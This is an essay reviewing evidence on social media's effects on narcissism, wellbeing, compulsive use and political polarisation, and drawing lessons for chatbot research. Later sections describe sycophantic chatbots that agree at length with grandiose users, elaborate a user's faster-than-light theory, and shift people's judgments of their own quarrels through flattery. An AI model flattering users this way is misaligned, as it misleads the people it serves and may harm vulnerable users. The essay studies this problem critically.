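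Reed, Bircek and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Social Media Use Moderates the Relationship between Initial Problematic Internet Use*, surveyed 74 British students twice, four months apart. Among those who used Facebook or Instagram, students whose internet use was more problematic at the start scored higher on narcissism at the end. They concluded that problematic use appears to drive narcissism. However, the regression they report didn't adjust for the students' initial narcissism, so it can't show that anyone became more narcissistic. Average narcissism fell slightly, from 12.89 to 12.33 out of 40. The researchers also classified Snapchat, a photo-sending app, as a mainly verbal platform.

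Vanhoffelen, Schreurs and Vandenbosch (2024) ran a better test in *Me, My Self-Presentations and I*, surveying 1,032 adolescents three times and separating lasting differences between them from changes within each one. When adolescents became more narcissistic than usual, they later posted more about their appearance, but posting didn't predict later narcissism. Whether they received positive feedback on their posts made no difference. This is the closest social media research has come to testing whether praise makes people narcissistic, and the study found no sign that it does.

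*Narcissists are more likely to become addicted to social networking sites* (Hedrih, 2025) describes another panel study, of 339 Polish adults, which found the opposite of a spiral. Most forms of narcissism were associated with more symptoms of social media addiction when both were measured at the same time. But when people became more admiration-seeking or more hostile to rivals, their addiction symptoms later tended to fall, and when their symptoms rose, these traits later tended to fall.

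The narcissism epidemic itself now looks doubtful. In *Egos deflating with the Great Recession*, Twenge and her colleagues found that American students' narcissism scores rose between 1982 and 2008, then returned to their original levels. *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic* found a small decline between the 1990s and the 2010s, after adjusting for questions that generations seemed to interpret differently. *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?*, which covers 546,225 people in 1,105 studies, found that scores fell between 1982 and 2023.

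These papers disagree about whether narcissism ever rose, but none found it rising as nearly everyone began using social media. According to PsyPost's *Study finds narcissism levels dropped in the United States*, Twenge and her colleagues suggested that social media might have reduced narcissism, because young people's happiness and self-esteem declined after it became popular. A trend over decades can't rule out a small effect in either direction, because there were also recessions and many other changes. Still, seventeen years after the book, there is little good evidence that social media creates narcissism.

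### Wellbeing in surveys

The claim that social media makes young people unhappy has held up better, but the average effect seems to be small. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. The result of such an analysis can depend on which questions researchers combine and what they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of reasonable versions. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with wellbeing than technology use did.

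That correlation may be too low, because people are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones. A 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the use people reported and the use their devices recorded. If the errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.38

An observed correlation of 0.06 could therefore reflect a true one of about 0.16. But the errors may not be random. Unhappy people might overestimate their use because they feel guilty about it, which would make the observed correlation too high.

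Panel studies have not found a consistent direction of effect between social media use and well-being. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, found that use and life satisfaction each affected the other slightly, and described the effects as "small at best". In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, which followed people from early to late adolescence, those who were more depressed than usual used social media slightly more a year later (0.13), but greater use didn't predict later depression (0.01). *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, a 2025 study of younger American children, found roughly the reverse. Children who used social media more than usual were later slightly more depressed, but depression didn't predict later use.

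Age may partly explain the disagreement. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* found mostly no link between use and later life satisfaction, but heavier use predicted lower satisfaction at some ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. With so many combinations of age and sex to test, some of these links could be due to chance.

For adults, the estimated links between social media use and life satisfaction are tiny. *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being* found that an extra hour of social media a day predicted a fall of 0.002 points in life satisfaction a year later. A one-point rise in life satisfaction predicted seven and a half minutes' less use a day. The paper reports that the second link was significantly stronger, but it compares points per hour with hours per point, so the comparison is weak evidence of which causes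 which.

Recent Australian papers draw similar conclusions about the research as a whole. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations between social media use and mental health. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* calls the associations weak or inconsistent, and attributes this partly to early studies that measured screen time but not what people were doing.

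A small average can also hide opposite effects. In 2020 Ine Beyens and colleagues published a study of 63 Dutch teenagers who answered short surveys six times a day for a week. After scrolling through other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% felt about the same. Each teenager answered only about 34 times, so some probably ended up in the wrong group by chance. A later study by the same research group followed 300 teenagers for three weeks and measured self-esteem instead. It found little or no effect in 88%, a negative effect in 8%, and a positive effect in 4%.

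These changes occurred over a few hours, so they reflect passing states. Even so, parents who say social media upsets their child and researchers who find almost no average effect could both be right.

### When people gave up Facebook and when it arrived

Trials show cause and effect more clearly than surveys do. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts.

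In 2025, Allcott and colleagues published two larger trials that found smaller effects. About 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users gave up their accounts for either six weeks or one week before the 2020 election. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week group scored better than the one-week group by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, though the team had not planned those comparisons.

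In Zhao and colleagues' AI deactivation trial, which also used a control group that stopped briefly, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Loneliness isn't the same as general wellbeing, but the effect is similar in size to the one for Facebook, so it is hard to argue that AI assistants are already doing far more harm than Facebook to the average person willing to give them up.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. In 2022 Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with those at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Differences between students who joined and those who didn't can't explain this, because the comparison includes everyone at each college.

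The researchers also used students' background characteristics to estimate how likely each was to develop a mental illness. Among those at highest risk, Facebook's arrival led more students to seek mental health care. This looks somewhat like amplification, but the researchers estimated general risk, not how depressed each student was before Facebook arrived.

Students' answers suggested that comparing themselves unfavourably with others was a main reason for the harm. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so for nearly all this period people's profiles were apparently enough to cause harm without any feed, algorithmic or otherwise.

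### Whether social media is compulsive

There is fairly strong evidence that people use social media more than they want to. In a trial published in 2022, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some of about 2,000 American smartphone users to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. Use fell by 39% while the payments lasted. It was still 19% lower in the next three weeks and 12% lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that part of people's use was habit.

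The researchers gave other participants an app for setting daily limits on their own use. Nobody paid them to use it, but their screen time on these apps fell by about 16%. People who are happy with how much they scroll have no reason to set limits. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

That figure depends on an economic model, and it measures overuse, not addiction. A woman who scrolls 20 minutes longer than she intended each night has a self-control problem in this sense, even if it does her little harm. But the trial didn't need a questionnaire about withdrawal or tolerance, so it avoids many of the problems with chatbot dependence scales. Researchers could run the same test on people who use companion apps. If users accepted limits and kept to them, that would be better evidence of unwanted use than if they agreed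 that they "find it difficult to stop".

### Australia's ban for under-16s

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. So far, the ban has changed too little to be a good test of whether social media harms children.

eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% about three months after it began. The share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, because children can watch many videos without an account or borrow someone else's. Among those who still had an account, half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

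Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing didn't change measurably. Neither did children's own reports of problematic use, although parents thought their children were a little less bothered when they couldn't go online. Most of the children (65.4%) said the ban hadn't affected them.

This is very weak evidence about whether social media is harmful. Even if giving it up improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the adult trials found, the average would rise by only about 0.009 standard deviations if 4.4% of children gave it up. The evaluation also had no control group, and its first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and its second a few months into the next.

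Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared adolescents just below 16 with those just above and found no clear difference in social media use. But they had 408 participants at follow-up and had planned the study to detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

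The eSafety evaluation found that children's use of AI chatbots, assistants and companions didn't change significantly after the ban, though they messaged and played online games more often. Most of them were still using social media, so they had little to replace. The eSafety Commissioner plans further surveys until late 2027. If platforms start enforcing the rules, those surveys will be better evidence of whether children replace social media with chatbots.

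### Political feeds

The third claim most resembles the worry about sycophantic chatbots. A feed that learns what people like might show liberals more liberal posts and conservatives more conservative ones, so that both sides' views grow stronger and move further apart.

Two large trials on Meta's platforms found no sign of this. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one in date order for a randomly chosen group of users for three months. The trial included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political views were no less polarised at the end. In a companion trial, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. That didn't make their views measurably more moderate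 either.

The trials changed what people saw for a few months, after many of them had used Facebook for years. Critics also pointed out that Meta had temporarily altered its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group wasn't seeing quite the usual feed.

Trials on X, formerly Twitter, had different results. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks. People who switched from date order to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues, but those who switched the other way didn't move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

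X's algorithm had a real effect, but it seems to have pushed people in one direction, as a newspaper with a political slant might. That isn't amplification as defined here, which would have moved liberals to the left and conservatives to the right. The trial also found no significant change in how much people disliked the other side.

In a 2025 paper, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile partisan posts more directly. They gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that moved these posts up or down their feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of the posts and colder when they saw more. Supporters of both parties reacted about equally.

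Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about posts the algorithm had picked for them and posts they would have seen in date order. Of the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in date order. Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political posts to the ones in date order. The algorithm had learned from what people clicked on and replied to, and people often reply to things that annoy them.

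The researchers then worked out what a feed would contain if it ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. It would have fewer angry posts, but perhaps more posts from the user's own side. Developers who train chatbots on people's stated preferences instead of their engagement similarly risk encouraging sycophancy.

### How a feed differs from a chatbot

| | Social media feed | Chatbot |
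|---|---|---|
| Source of the material | Posts by other people | A reply written for this user |
| What shapes it | Accounts followed, clicks and viewing time | What the user has just typed, and sometimes earlier chats |
| Audience for what the user writes | Friends, followers or strangers | Usually nobody else |
| Opportunity for envy | Constant | Slight |
| Likely response to a bad idea | Silence, criticism or support | Often support |

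The best-supported explanations of how social media harms people depend on users comparing themselves with others and being seen by an audience. Braghieri and colleagues' results point to comparison. Evidence for the role of an audience comes from *Longitudinal Change in Appearance-Related Social Media Consciousness and Depressive Symptoms*, a panel study of 1,594 young adolescents. Those who became more preoccupied with how they looked to others on social media were later more depressed, while depression didn't clearly predict later preoccupation.

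Social comparison doesn't fully explain how social media affects people. Lilly's *Social media use does not increase individual-based relative deprivation* used five years of surveys and found that people who increased their social media use didn't come to feel worse off than others. People may get used to seeing other people's holidays, or the harm may depend more on whom they follow than on how long they scroll.

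Talking to a chatbot doesn't involve envying other people's holidays or trying to impress followers. Someone who feels ugly after an hour on Instagram might well feel better after an hour with Replika. So if social comparison caused most of the harm from social media, evidence of that harm gives little reason to expect chatbots to be harmful too.

An audience also keeps people in check, though. A man who posts that he is a genius may get a few likes and a rude comment, while a sycophantic chatbot may agree with him at length. Social media may have failed to create narcissists partly because most people's posts attract so little admiration. Chatbots may supply that admiration, so the reassuring evidence on narcissism applies less well to them than it first appears to.

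A feed also shows only posts that people have already written. Someone who thinks he has discovered faster-than-light travel will find few posts about his own theory, so he eventually has to read about something else. A chatbot can discuss the theory for as long as he likes and add new equations to it.

Social media and chatbots also affect non-users differently. When Facebook arrived at a college, it changed social life even for students who never joined, because parties and gossip moved online. Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, so non-users should notice less. But if half of someone's friends start confiding in ChatGPT, they may call her less often. A trial that assigns chatbots to individuals who don't know each other can't detect this effect, but researchers could detect it by assigning whole student residences or workplaces to use them.

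### What chatbot researchers can learn from this

Selection explained much of what first looked like an effect of social media. Narcissists posted more, and in some panel studies, depressed teenagers later used social media more. Chatbot users show closely similar patterns, so researchers should expect surveys to exaggerate the effect of chatbots until a better design shows otherwise. But the deactivation trials and research on Facebook's arrival at colleges both found small harms from social media that selection can't explain.

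Social media researchers also spent years measuring the wrong thing. "Hours of screen time" combined messaging a friend with staring at strangers' bodies, and people couldn't estimate their hours accurately. "Frequency of AI use" has the same weakness. But chatbot researchers have an advantage because a chat log records exactly what the user said and what the chatbot replied, whereas a record of time on Instagram doesn't show what someone looked at or how they reacted. With users' consent, researchers could measure how often a chatbot flattered each person as well as how long they talked.

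In the trial on X, the algorithm's effect persisted after researchers turned the algorithm off. If they had only tested turning it off, they might have concluded that it had no effect. A trial that takes chatbots away could mislead researchers in the same way.

The large social media trials found average effects between 0.04 and 0.09 standard deviations. If chatbots have similar effects, most chatbot trials so far had little chance of detecting them.

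### An old panic or a stronger exposure

Sceptics think the fear of chatbots repeats a mistake made about earlier media. In 1941, Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Orben used this example in a 2020 paper on what she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. In her account, a new technology alarms parents and politicians, who ask researchers for quick answers. Researchers start from scratch, with crude measures and one-off surveys. By the time better evidence arrives, the public is worried about a newer technology.

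Much of the early chatbot research fits this description. Several teams adapted older addiction scales, and most studies surveyed people once. The earlier claim that social media creates narcissists is also a reason for caution. Respected psychologists made it, it sounded plausible, and a real correlation supported it, but the argument failed. Finding that narcissists use chatbots more would likewise not be enough to show that chatbots create narcissists.

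However, earlier alarms don't show that the present one is false. Research on social media did find small average harms, larger ones among some vulnerable people, and a good deal of use that people themselves would rather avoid. Even a small average effect can be important when it applies to a billion people.

People who think chatbots affect users more strongly than earlier media can point to how closely chatbots resemble a person. Unlike radio or Instagram, a chatbot can answer a lonely child or give advice about a marriage at three in the morning. It responds privately to the user's own fears and plans, and can take the place of a friend who might have disagreed. A single flattering conversation also changed how people judged their own quarrels much more than months of a different feed changed their politics.

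That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the chatbot experiments measured people's opinions about a dispute minutes after the chatbot had given its verdict, whereas the feed trials measured political attitudes people had held for years. In trials lasting weeks, chatbots have mostly had small or undetectable effects on loneliness and wellbeing, much like social media.

The sceptics have the better case about the average user, at least over a few weeks. Their case is much weaker for people who talk to a companion for hours a day or are close to a psychotic episode, because we can learn very little about them from a small average effect. If a technology made one user in a hundred worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would change by 0.01 standard deviations, which even the largest trials of Facebook couldn't have detected.

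Researchers have started testing the effects of chatbots sooner than they did with social media. Facebook was 14 years old when Allcott and colleagues first paid people to leave it, whereas OpenAI and MIT Media Lab published the first results of their chatbot trial less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.
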